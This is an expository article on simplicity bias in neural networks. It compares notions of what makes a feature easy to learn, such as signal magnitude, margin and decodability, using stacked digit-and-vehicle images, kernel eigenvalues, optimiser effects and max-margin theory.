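# What makes a feature easy in theories of simplicity bias

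## Simplicity bias and the six meanings of an easy feature

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their input even where more complicated functions would fit the training data as well or better. Researchers first invoked it to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels still tend to find rules that hold on new data. But it can also lead to errors. When a dataset offers an easy feature and a hard one, a network may rely on the easy one alone, and it then fails wherever that feature stops matching the label. The usual example is a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass behind them. Theories of simplicity bias mostly predict that networks will favour the easy feature, but they differ on what makes a feature easy.

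One dataset shows why the disagreement has lasted. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small colour photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. They trained four standard image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on 50,000 of these images. All four reached 100% accuracy, and all four ignored the photograph. Shuffling the photographs among the images left the outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. Yet the photograph predicts the label nearly as well as the digit does, since GoogLeNet told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse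 Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a plain four-layer network. Swapping in digits of the opposite class flipped nearly every prediction, and swapping the vehicles had no visible effect.

The digit and the photograph differ in many ways at once. The digit is a bright stroke on a black background, a linear rule separates zeros from ones, handwritten zeros look more alike than cars do, and a few pixels are enough to tell the digits apart, so almost any theory of ease is consistent with the result. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) narrows the possibilities a little. In its stacked images, the top half always matched the label, but it was harder to learn than the bottom half in some datasets and easier in others. Blanking out the top half left a ResNet18 network with more than 98% accuracy when that half was harder, but only about 50%, the level of guessing, when it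 was easier. Correlation with the label therefore does not determine which feature a network uses. But exchanging one image collection for another changes contrast, shape and variety together, so the experiment cannot show which of them makes a feature easy.

### Features, shortcuts and predictivity

A feature is a function of the input that carries information about the label, such as colour or shape. In the stacked images, "which digit" and "which vehicle" are both features. Some theorists don't require a feature to carry information about the label, and count any function from the input to a number as one. This broader definition helps in proofs, but most of the functions it includes don't correspond to anything a person would name.

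The core feature is the one that defines the task. A shortcut feature is correlated with the label in training, and a model may use it instead. Which feature is core depends on what the designer wants, because nothing in the stacked images themselves makes the vehicle the core. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three formal definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that fails when the data change, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes can break. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) adds a stricter condition, that during training the spurious feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks. The digit in the stacked images would fail that condition, because the vehicle already determines the label.

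Predictivity is the share of training examples on which a feature alone gives the right label. Digit and vehicle both have a predictivity of 100%, even though no network recovers the vehicle from the pixels without error. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) pair predictivity with availability, which they define as whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity warrants. This definition leaves open what availability consists of, and the notions of ease are rival accounts of that.

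### Training, margin and the kernel

Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how the loss, a measure of error, would change with each weight, then moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example with label y of +1 or −1 and network output f(x) is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The example's effect on the weights scales with 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), which is 0.5 when the output is zero and below 0.01 once y·f(x) reaches 5. Once an easy feature lets the network classify an example correctly by a wide margin, that example has almost no further effect on the weights, so the network learns little about a second feature from it.

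Training data are separable when some model in the given class can classify them without error. On separable data, cross-entropy never reaches zero, because scaling up the outputs of an error-free model always lowers the loss further. Many boundaries classify such data perfectly, so we can't predict from the training error alone which one gradient descent will approach.

The margin is the distance from a training example to the decision boundary, and the margin of a whole classifier is the smallest such distance. For linear models on linearly separable data, theorists have proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy converges to the direction of the boundary with the largest margin. The margin depends on the space in which distance is measured. The input-space margin uses the raw input, and the feature-space margin uses the space in which the model is linear. A boundary with a wide margin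 in one space can have a narrow margin in the other.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a similarity function that governs the training of very wide networks. Two inputs are similar under it if the weight changes that move the output on one also move the output on the other. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during training and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The kernel splits the training problem into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. Under squared-error loss, the remaining error along a direction shrinks as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*). A direction with ten times the eigenvalue therefore reduces its error by the same factor in a tenth of the time. Some theories call these directions "features", though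 a single direction may mix colour, shape and background in a way no person would describe as one thing.

### Learned first, relied on, or readable

"The network learns the easy feature" can mean three things. The network may pick up the feature early in training. The trained network may rely on the feature, so that its output changes when the feature changes. Or the feature may be readable from the network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers produce. Theories of simplicity bias often predict one of these, and readers assume the prediction also holds for the others.

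A network that learns a feature early may not rely on it at the end of training. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on coloured digits in which colour was the shortcut. The classifier learned colour quickly, but the digit's identity later came to dominate. The outcome depends heavily on how closely the shortcut matches the label. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a sweep on CIFAR-10 with a planted shortcut. When the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label, at 0.5, the final network reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 58.5% at a correlation of 0.95 and to 10.2% at 1.0, which is about chance for ten classes, so in that last case the network had never moved on to the real features. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on artificial yes-or-no features with an unlimited supply of fresh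 examples. There the core feature eventually dominated even when the shortcut agreed with it 99% of the time. They also found tasks in which a network learns both features at once, so neither is clearly learned first.

Learning speed and final weight can respond to the same change in opposite ways. Lim and colleagues analyse a linear model in which a feature has magnitude m and appears in a share p of the training examples, and s is the average variance within groups of similar examples. The feature's eigenvalue is s + pm², so a larger magnitude always speeds up learning. Its final weight is pm/(s + pm²), which falls with m once m is large. Lim and colleagues interpret this fall as declining influence on the position of the decision boundary. But the feature's contribution to the output, its weight times its magnitude, keeps rising with m. "Influence after training" therefore needs a definition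 before anyone can test it.

Researchers usually test a model's reliance on a feature by intervening on it. Shah and colleagues shuffle one feature across examples and leave everything else in place. The model depends on that feature if accuracy drops to chance, and is invariant to it if accuracy doesn't change. When two noisy features are correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier makes some use of the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues subtract the ideal classifier's reliance from the model's and call the remainder shortcut bias.

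Readability requires a different test, in which an experimenter freezes the network and trains a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to recover the feature from the network's activations. The probe's accuracy is the feature's linear decodability. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applied this test to stacked images much like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top digit matched the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of test images, those in which top and bottom disagreed. A probe could still recover the bottom image with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When the bottom image was a car or truck, a probe could recover it with high accuracy only if the top digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, instead of all of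 them.

For that hard case, Yunis reports that a probe on the middle layers of five networks, taken from early rounds of a procedure meant to force out new features, told cars from trucks about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. He warns that this figure is probably too high, since the probe was nearly as large as the network it examined. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) also shows that the early layers of an untrained network already help a probe classify digits, so a successful probe on a trained network may be picking up information that was there before training.

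Information can also affect a network's output before a linear probe can easily read it, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes. Qiu and colleagues found that shortcut features stayed readable after their networks had fully learned the core feature. A claim that a network has "not learned" a feature is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test used.

### Six notions of ease

Qiu and colleagues remark that different works use "drastically different notions" of easiness, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds "no consensus" on what simple means. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) merges some of these notions. It equates a feature's "strength" in gradient starvation, a theory of how one feature slows the learning of another, both with the feature's correlation with the label and with what Shah and colleagues call simple. Shah and colleagues,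 however, measure simplicity differently, by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that a feature requires.

| Notion | A feature is easy when | Quantity measured | Property of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal magnitude | it makes a large numerical contribution to the input | size of that contribution, or the number of pixels or copies that carry it | data alone |
| Margin | it keeps the classes far apart | distance from training examples to the decision boundary | data alone for the widest possible boundary in the input; data and model in feature space |
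| Input dimension | it depends on few directions of the input | dimension of the smallest projection that preserves it | data alone |
| Nonlinearity | its relation to the label is close to linear | fewest linear pieces in a boundary that makes best use of it | data alone |
| Noise | its value varies little within a class | variance within the class, or share of corrupted values | data alone |
| Linear decodability | a linear classifier can read it before training | accuracy of a probe on the untrained network's activations | data and model |

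The last column matters because a notion that depends only on the data ranks the features the same way for every network. Such a notion cannot fully explain what makes a feature easy if two architectures trained on identical data come to rely on different features. Hermann and colleagues report a case close to this, in which linear networks showed little shortcut bias and networks with a single nonlinear layer showed a clear one. Decodability before training avoids this problem because it can change with the architecture. But it explains less, since it shows only that a feature is already easy to decode from a particular network, not why.

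Some of the six meanings vary by author, and some overlap. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) defines difficulty by the least complex network that can extract a feature. This resembles the count of linear pieces but also depends on the class of models considered. Noise overlaps with predictivity when it flips a feature's value and makes it disagree with the label, but noise that only spreads the values out without moving them across the boundary doesn't change predictivity.

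Paren's catalogue includes meanings beyond these six, such as low frequency, meaning that a function varies slowly across the input, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses a notion related to Kolmogorov complexity that, unlike the six, takes the amount of data into account. It models a network as a compressor that minimises the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors on N training examples. The bits for the rule are fixed and the bits for the errors grow with N, so a crude shortcut gives the smaller total on a small dataset, while a more accurate, more complicated rule gives the smaller total on a larger one.

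Paren doubts that the choice of measure matters much in practice, because the measures are likely to be highly correlated except in carefully constructed functions. He may be right about natural images, and the digit and the car fit his point. The choice would still matter to anyone who wants to change which features a network uses, because dimming a shortcut lowers its magnitude without changing the shape of the boundary it needs. If the measures are correlated in natural images, those images are also a poor way to decide between the theories. Hermann and colleagues instead build artificial inputs by adding two signals together and multiplying one of them by a chosen factor, which doesn't change its predictivity or its linear relation to the label. Even this doesn't isolate magnitude completely, because the multiplication also moves the two classes further apart in the input and so widens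 the margin.

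## Signal magnitude and redundancy

On the simplest account, a feature is easy when it makes a large numerical contribution to the input, because gradient descent then learns it sooner. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. If a feature z takes the values +1 and −1 and enters the input as x₁ = az, the steps on w₁ are proportional to a. The model then multiplies w₁ by az, so the feature's contribution to the output grows at a rate proportional to a². Tripling a, for example, makes the contribution grow nine times as fast.

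### Speed and final reliance

The same square appears when we track the errors on all the training examples at once. Let r be the list of errors, one per example, and let K be the matrix of similarities between every pair of examples. For a linear model, the similarity is the dot product of the two inputs divided by the number of examples. Under squared-error loss and very small steps, the errors change at the rate dr/dt = −ηKr, where η is the learning rate. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. For such a pattern, the equation becomes dr/dt = −ηλr, so the error decays as exp(−ηλt), as mentioned earlier. In a very wide network, the NTK replaces the dot product and the rest of the argument stays the same.

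For example, two independent features, z₁ and z₂, each equally often +1 and −1, might enter the input as 3z₁ and z₂. The target is z₁ + z₂, so the model needs both. The eigenvalues are 9 and 1. When ηt reaches 0.51, the error along z₁ has shrunk to 1% of its starting value, while 60% of the error along z₂ remains. The second error doesn't fall to 1% until ηt reaches 4.6. Magnitude affects only the order of learning in this example, because both errors eventually vanish. The final weights are 1/3 on the first input and 1 on the second, so the two features contribute equally to the output.

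When two features are redundant, meaning that no training example separates them, a difference in magnitude can permanently determine which one a model relies on. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both equal the label y in every training example. Every training input is then y times (3, 1), so gradient descent from zero weights can only move along the line through (3, 1). It stops at the weights (0.3, 0.1), where the first feature contributes 0.9 of the output and the second 0.1. Flipping the second feature in a test example leaves an output of 0.8 in the right direction, while flipping the first gives 0.8 in the wrong direction. Cross-entropy gives the same nine-to-one split because its gradients lie on the same line.

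A feature can also be large because the input repeats it. If n coordinates all carry az, each weight grows at the old rate, but the output adds up n contributions, so the total grows as n·a². Nine copies at magnitude 1 therefore have the same effect as one copy at magnitude 3. The dot product of any two inputs is the same in both cases, and the kernel of a wide fully connected network depends only on the inputs' dot products and lengths. The size of an object in an image is thus a kind of magnitude. An evenly coloured patch with four times the pixels adds as much to the dot product as a patch with twice the pixel values. This equivalence is only a rough guide for convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights across the image.

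*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives an eigenvalue for data with several classes. It has the same form as the s + pm² of Lim and colleagues, with the length of the class's average input in place of m, so frequency matters as well as magnitude. The paper also examines Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose tint matches the label in 99% of the training images. Colour, a common example of a shortcut, is the larger signal in this dataset, because the directions in which the pixels vary most correspond to colour and the information about digit shape lies in weaker ones. Lim and colleagues likewise found that shortcut features aligned more closely than the intended features with the top eigenfunctions of the NTK, although they predicted the label less well.

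### Two layers and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is harder to analyse because an example's effect on the weights fades as the network becomes confident about it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) solves a special case exactly. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive values through and output zero for negative ones. Its confidence in the right answer for class k depends on time only through the product ‖xₖ‖·pₖ·t, where ‖xₖ‖ is the norm (length) of the class's input and pₖ is the share of training examples in that class. The time to reach a given confidence is therefore roughly inversely proportional to input norm times class frequency. If two classes are equally common, one with norm 3 needs a third of the time of one with norm 1. If the class with norm 3 makes up a quarter of the data, the advantage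 disappears, since 3 × 0.25 = 1 × 0.75.

The speed-up is three rather than nine because two weights act in series. The output is u = ch, where h is the hidden unit's response to the input and c is the outer weight. The response h grows in proportion to ‖x‖²c, and c grows in proportion to h. In the simplest case of the proof, h = ‖x‖c at the start and throughout training. The output then grows at the rate 2‖x‖u/(1 + exp(u)), which for a given u scales with ‖x‖ rather than ‖x‖². The exponent in "magnitude squared" therefore depends on the architecture and the starting weights, but larger inputs are still learned first.

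The proof needs strong assumptions. Each class must consist of a single vector repeated many times, though Tachet des Combes and colleagues can relax this to several vectors per class if those vectors are at right angles to one another. Examples from different classes must also activate different hidden units at the start of training. More importantly for simplicity bias, the two vectors belong to different classes and never occur in the same example. The theorem therefore predicts which class the network will first classify with confidence, but it doesn't directly predict which of two features in one image the network will use. The same paper addresses that question when it introduces gradient starvation.

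When deep linear networks, which stack several layers with no nonlinearity between them, are trained by gradient descent from small starting weights, they learn the main directions of the data one at a time. The direction with the largest singular value is learned first, and a direction with singular value s takes time proportional to 1/s. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates this classical result and compares it with how other optimisers behave.

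Depth also lets training change the similarities between examples. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculate how one gradient step changes them at each layer. The step adds a pattern in which a feature of magnitude 3 counts nine times as much as an equally predictive feature of magnitude 1. The addition grows with the layer number ℓ as ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, which is 1 for the first layer and 204 for the eighth. But the first step alone doesn't shift the balance between one feature and another, because every prediction changes by the same factor when Bhandarkar and Hanin fit a regression to the altered features.

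### Setting magnitude against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues generate artificial inputs in which a feature's predictivity and magnitude can be set separately. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. Within a class, each number follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. Predictivity is the probability that a number has the same sign as the label, and it depends only on μ. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. To form the input, they multiply each number by a random direction in a 100-dimensional space and by an amplification factor α, then add the two vectors. They intend amplification to cover both widening a feature's range of values and adding more copies of it.

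They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two hidden numbers. Their reliance score, which ranges from −1 to +1, is the agreement between the network's decisions and the sign of the shortcut, minus the agreement with the sign of the core feature. The shortcut bias is this score minus the score of linear discriminant analysis, which finds the best possible boundary for such data. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the best boundary gives the shortcut about two-fifths as much weight as the core feature.

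The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLU units and was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied more on the shortcut even where the core feature was more predictive. Hermann and colleagues also varied the architecture, with the amplification ratio fixed at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, and found that the bias grew with depth. The main result also held when they changed the correlation between the features to 0.4 or 0.8.

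The activation function had a large effect on shortcut bias. In a two-layer network with an amplification ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, ReLU and tanh units both produced more of this bias than linear units did. The same contrast appeared with a single hidden layer, as noted earlier, and Hermann and colleagues prove a matching result for very wide networks. The example with magnitudes 3 and 1 suggests why. The two features vary partly independently in these data, so a linear model has one best solution, and amplifying an input only shrinks its weight in that solution. With enough training, the linear model reaches the same boundary at any amplification. A nonlinear network can represent many more functions, and magnitude can affect which of them it reaches. Both kinds of network therefore learn large signals faster, but lasting shortcut bias in this experiment also requires the nonlinearity.

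### Object size, backgrounds and text

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested shape, texture and colour features in controlled images. When two objects in an image pointed to different labels, the classifiers tended to choose the label of the object with more pixels. They preferred features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the feature was a shape, a texture or a colour. This may help explain the finding that image classifiers rely on texture more than shape, since a texture often fills much more of the picture. Hermann and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Tartaglini and colleagues made a background texture gradually more transparent, and pretrained models increasingly classified by shape. Transparency changes pixel values but not area, so the two experiments together cover both forms of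 magnitude.

Hermann and colleagues also turned their artificial data into images. A circle represented the shortcut and a square the core feature, and the colour of each encoded its hidden number. They placed both shapes at random, without overlap, in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and varied the circle from one to five times its base size of 400 pixels. Larger circles made a ResNet-18 more biased towards the shortcut. When the circle was four times its base size, the network was biased towards it even where it was less predictive than the square. These ratios are far below the 64 in the vector experiments, but those experiments used a different architecture and optimiser, so we can't compare the two scales directly.

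Hermann and colleagues also used more realistic images from Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised that of the background. The network became much worse at classifying birds on the "wrong" background, and its accuracy dropped far more steeply than an optimal classifier's. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on these mismatched images. Background changes also affected a ResNet-50 network that was pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and learned only a new final layer.

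The Waterbirds results fit the magnitude account but don't isolate it, because a larger bird both covers more pixels and shows more detail. Adding noise to the background made the network rely on the background less, which goes against a naive reading of magnitude, since noise makes the pixel values vary more. The part of the signal that carries information about the label must be what matters, and total pixel variation is a poor measure of that. The test on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, is even weaker evidence about magnitude. The task was to predict the label "attractive", with smiling as the other feature, and the network again responded to smiling more than an optimal classifier would. But Hermann and colleagues varied only the predictivity of smiling, so the result shows that smiling is highly available without showing why.

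Magnitude can also describe a network's activations. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a project that used an automated research tool from Redwood Research, trained classifiers on passages in which two text features always occurred together. In one case, all the code had Spanish text and all the prose was in English. The project then tested which feature each classifier followed on the mismatched combinations. It covered 37 features and 1,326 such contests on the language model Qwen3-1.7B. A linear probe on the model's averaged activations mostly followed the feature that moved the activations further. A short calculation predicts this. If the two features shift the activations by vectors dA and dB, the probe points roughly along dA + dB, and its output on a mismatched passage is proportional to ‖dA‖² − ‖dB‖², so magnitude is squared here as it is in the linear model.

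The relation was much looser when the whole language model was fine-tuned, with a rank correlation of 0.63 for the averaged activations and 0.85 for activations at the point where the model answers. Single planted strings affected fine-tuning more than expected from their activations. A stronger presence in the text also did not reliably increase magnitude. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outright lie, moved the probe by only 0.22 nats (units of log-odds) on average and reversed one of 663 contests. The project's author warns that at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct.

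### Rescaling the inputs

Normalisation doesn't fully remove differences in signal magnitude, because they aren't only a matter of units. Standardising each input coordinate to a variance of 1 makes 3z₁ and z₂ equal in size, but it leaves nine copies of a feature in place. It also can't separate features that share coordinates, as in Hermann and colleagues' vectors, where every coordinate mixes the shortcut with the core feature.

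Standard image preprocessing changes even less. For their first Waterbirds test and for CelebA, Hermann and colleagues subtracted a fixed mean from each colour channel and divided by a fixed standard deviation. These constants are the same for every pixel, so they don't change how much of the picture the background fills. ResNet-18 also normalises activations between its layers, but the bias still appeared. Whitening is more thorough, because it rescales every direction of the data to equal variance. It would remove the difference in learning speed for a linear model, but it would also amplify directions that contain only noise.

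### Changing the optimiser

The derivation of a² assumes that a larger gradient produces a larger step. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Without the running averages, it uses only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by the same amount. A feature of magnitude 3 then adds to the output three times as fast as one of magnitude 1, instead of nine times. For two perfectly redundant features, the split becomes 75% to 25% instead of 90% to 10%.

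Copying a feature and scaling it also stop being equivalent under sign-based steps. Nine copies still contribute nine times as much as one, but a single copy at magnitude 3 contributes only three times as much. Hermann and colleagues used Adam to train their networks on circles and squares, so the effect of size in that test may come more from redundancy than from magnitude in the narrow sense.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam with SGD on several datasets that contain shortcuts. In one, the colour of a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner of each digit image matched the label in training, and the test images had the opposite colour. A two-layer network reached 66.6% accuracy with SGD and 86% with Adam. Another dataset was the stacked digits and vehicles, with the digit matching the label in 95% of the training images and the vehicle matching it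 in all of them. Accuracy on the worst group of test images was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. Adam reduced reliance on the shortcut in both cases, but the digit remained dominant in the second. These results show that the optimiser matters, but the features differ in more than magnitude, so equalised step sizes may not be the whole reason.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models, adjusts each update so that all directions in a weight matrix move by about the same amount. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues prove that, with an idealised version of Muon, a linear model learns every component at the same rate until each reaches its final value. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the same final values but learns large components first. On Colored-MNIST, models trained with Muon improved sooner than those trained with the other optimisers on digits whose colour didn't match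 the usual colour for their label.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that whether equalising the rates at which features are learned protects against shortcuts depends on which feature is larger. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, at a position that revealed the label, and measured the best accuracy that a convolutional network reached on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was dim, and Muon did better when it was bright. With a dim pixel, the digit is the larger signal and SGD learns it first, whereas Muon learns both at the same time. At an intensity of 1, the final SGD network relied more on the digit and the final Muon network relied more on the pixel, although both had trained on the same images. A ranking based only on the features' magnitude in the data could not predict both outcomes.

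The Muon used in practice may also differ from the idealised version. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines the approximations that make Muon fast enough for practical training. It shows that the practical update can amount to a gradient descent step plus a disturbance whose total is finite, so the weights stay within a bounded distance of those that gradient descent would reach. This result concerns the end of training, but the comparisons on coloured digits and bright pixels mostly concern what happens earlier.

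### Features beyond a linear readout

No amount of scaling helps a linear model learn some features. Suppose the label is +1 when z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and −1 when their signs differ, with all four sign combinations equally common. The average product of the label and either input is zero however much we amplify the inputs, so a linear model gets no consistent gradient from this feature.

A nonlinear network can learn such a feature, and magnitude then matters differently. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) gives an approximate formula for the eigenvalues of kernels like those of wide fully connected networks. A polynomial of degree k in a direction with variance v has eigenvalue cₖvᵏ, where the coefficient cₖ depends on the kernel and on the typical length of the inputs. Variance is magnitude squared, so with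 the coefficients fixed, tripling a feature's magnitude multiplies the eigenvalue of a linear function by 9 and that of a quadratic function by 81. A quadratic feature of magnitude 3 would therefore be learned before a linear feature of magnitude 1 whenever c₂ is more than 1/81 of c₁. Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases and find that it works well on several image datasets. Ordinary networks trained on one of these, CIFAR-5m, also learned polynomials in the predicted order.

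On this formula, magnitude can rank two features of the same degree, but comparing features of different degrees also requires the coefficients. Hermann and colleagues gave the core and shortcut features the same amplification but passed the core feature through additional random nonlinear layers. The networks were then biased towards the shortcut, a preference that magnitude doesn't explain. The coefficients also depend on the network's activation function, so changing that function can alter the ranking even on the same data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested different activation functions on collages of MNIST and CIFAR images. A network with ReLU units was prone to rely on the shortcut, while learned activation functions could steer a network towards either image. With enough training, however, the steered network still came to rely mainly on the simpler image.

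## Margin

On the margin account, a feature is easy when it separates the classes widely, because a boundary based on it can stay far from every training example. This account concerns the solution that training approaches, whereas signal magnitude mainly affects how fast a linear model learns a feature. It rests on the theorem, mentioned earlier, that gradient descent on cross-entropy drives a linear model towards the maximum-margin direction when the data are linearly separable.

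Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for a family of losses that includes the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The model's output is w·x, and its output margin on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The distance from the example to the boundary is the output margin divided by the length of w. Doubling w doubles every output margin without moving the boundary, so theorists fix the scale by requiring an output margin of at least 1 on every example. The shortest weight vector that meets this requirement, ŵ, gives the boundary with the largest margin, 1/‖ŵ‖. After t steps, the weights equal ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, so their direction approaches that of ŵ from any starting point.

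This happens because confidently classified examples lose their effect on the weights. Once the output margins are large, an example's effect is close to exp(−y(w·x)), so an example with an output margin of 10 has about 148 times the effect of one with an output margin of 15. As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and the weights become a combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin boundary.

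The loss shrinks as 1/t, but the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues illustrate this slow convergence with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, although the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They suggest that some kind of margin was still improving after the training error had reached zero.

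The limit also depends on the loss and the optimiser. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses whose tails decay too slowly, such as polynomial ones. In a small example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs, though later researchers have proved related margin results for Adam.

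### Input space and feature space

For a linear model on raw inputs, the input-space margin and the feature-space margin are the same. A network's last layer is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute. Soudry and colleagues note that their theorem covers this last layer if the earlier layers stop changing and produce separable features. In that case, the feature-space margin is the one that grows.

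A model that maximizes margin in feature space can rely on different features from one that maximizes it in input space. Suppose two input features both equal the label y = ±1 in every training example. The maximum-margin boundary in input space weights them equally. Now let a fixed first layer multiply the second feature by 10. The last layer needs w₁ + 10w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest-norm solution is (1, 10)/101, so the second feature supplies 99% of the output. Margin in feature space therefore depends on the first layer as well as the data.

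When every layer trains, the features change too. *Position* (2026) describes an extension of the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It also cites experiments by Lyu and Li on MNIST and CIFAR in which the margin, measured relative to the size of the weights, kept growing after training error reached zero. But a large margin in this sense doesn't guarantee that inputs are far from the decision boundary, and Shah and colleagues found networks whose input-space margins were much smaller than the data allowed.

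### Four points

*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a very small dataset that separates magnitude from margin. The core feature always equals the label y. The shortcut feature equals By on a share p of the examples and −By on the rest. The inputs are therefore four points, (±1, ±B), which occur with different frequencies.

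If the shortcut has magnitude B = 10 and agrees with the label with probability p = 0.9, the average of y times the input is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 for the shortcut. The first gradient step from zero weights is proportional to this average, because every example has equal weight in the gradient there. The shortcut therefore gets 8 times the core feature's weight, and its values are 10 times as large, so it contributes 80 times as much to the output. A model stopped after this step misclassifies every example in which the two features disagree.

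The maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut zero weight. It must satisfy w₁ + 10w₂ ≥ 1 on the examples where the features agree and w₁ − 10w₂ ≥ 1 where they disagree. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0). The same holds for any B and for any predictivity below 100%. If the features never disagreed, the second condition would disappear and the shortcut would supply 99% of the output, as in the example with the fixed first layer. A single disagreeing example reduces the shortcut's share of the output in the limit from 99% to zero. In this dataset, the model first learns the feature with the larger magnitude, then converges to the maximum-margin solution.

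Nagarajan and colleagues also derive what happens in between, using the exponential loss, exp(−y·f(x)), which behaves like the logistic loss once outputs are large. Let u be the shortcut's contribution to the output. Examples that agree with the shortcut raise u at a rate proportional to 0.9·exp(−u), and those that disagree lower it at a rate proportional to 0.1·exp(u). The two balance at u = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, a limit set by the shortcut's predictivity. If training starts from zero weights, u never exceeds this limit, and the shortcut's magnitude affects only how quickly u approaches it.

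The core feature's contribution can grow without limit because no example contradicts it. Once u has settled, this contribution grows roughly as ln(1 + 0.6t), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. It overtakes the shortcut's contribution at about t = 3.3, and from then on the model classifies all four points correctly. The shortcut's contribution is still 17% of the core feature's at t = 1,000, and 8% at t = 1,000,000. This can matter if the shortcut is stronger in test examples than in training. At ten times its original size, the shortcut contributes 11, which the core feature's contribution doesn't exceed until t is about 98,000.

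### Geometric skew

Real data differ from the four points, even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and converted each image into 50,000 random features so that a linear rule could separate the classes. They added a shortcut coordinate of +100 or −100. As its predictivity rose from 50% to 100%, the maximum-margin classifier became steadily less accurate on test images with the shortcut reversed. Two classes of CIFAR-10 gave similar results. Slow convergence can't explain this, because these classifiers were already at the limit.

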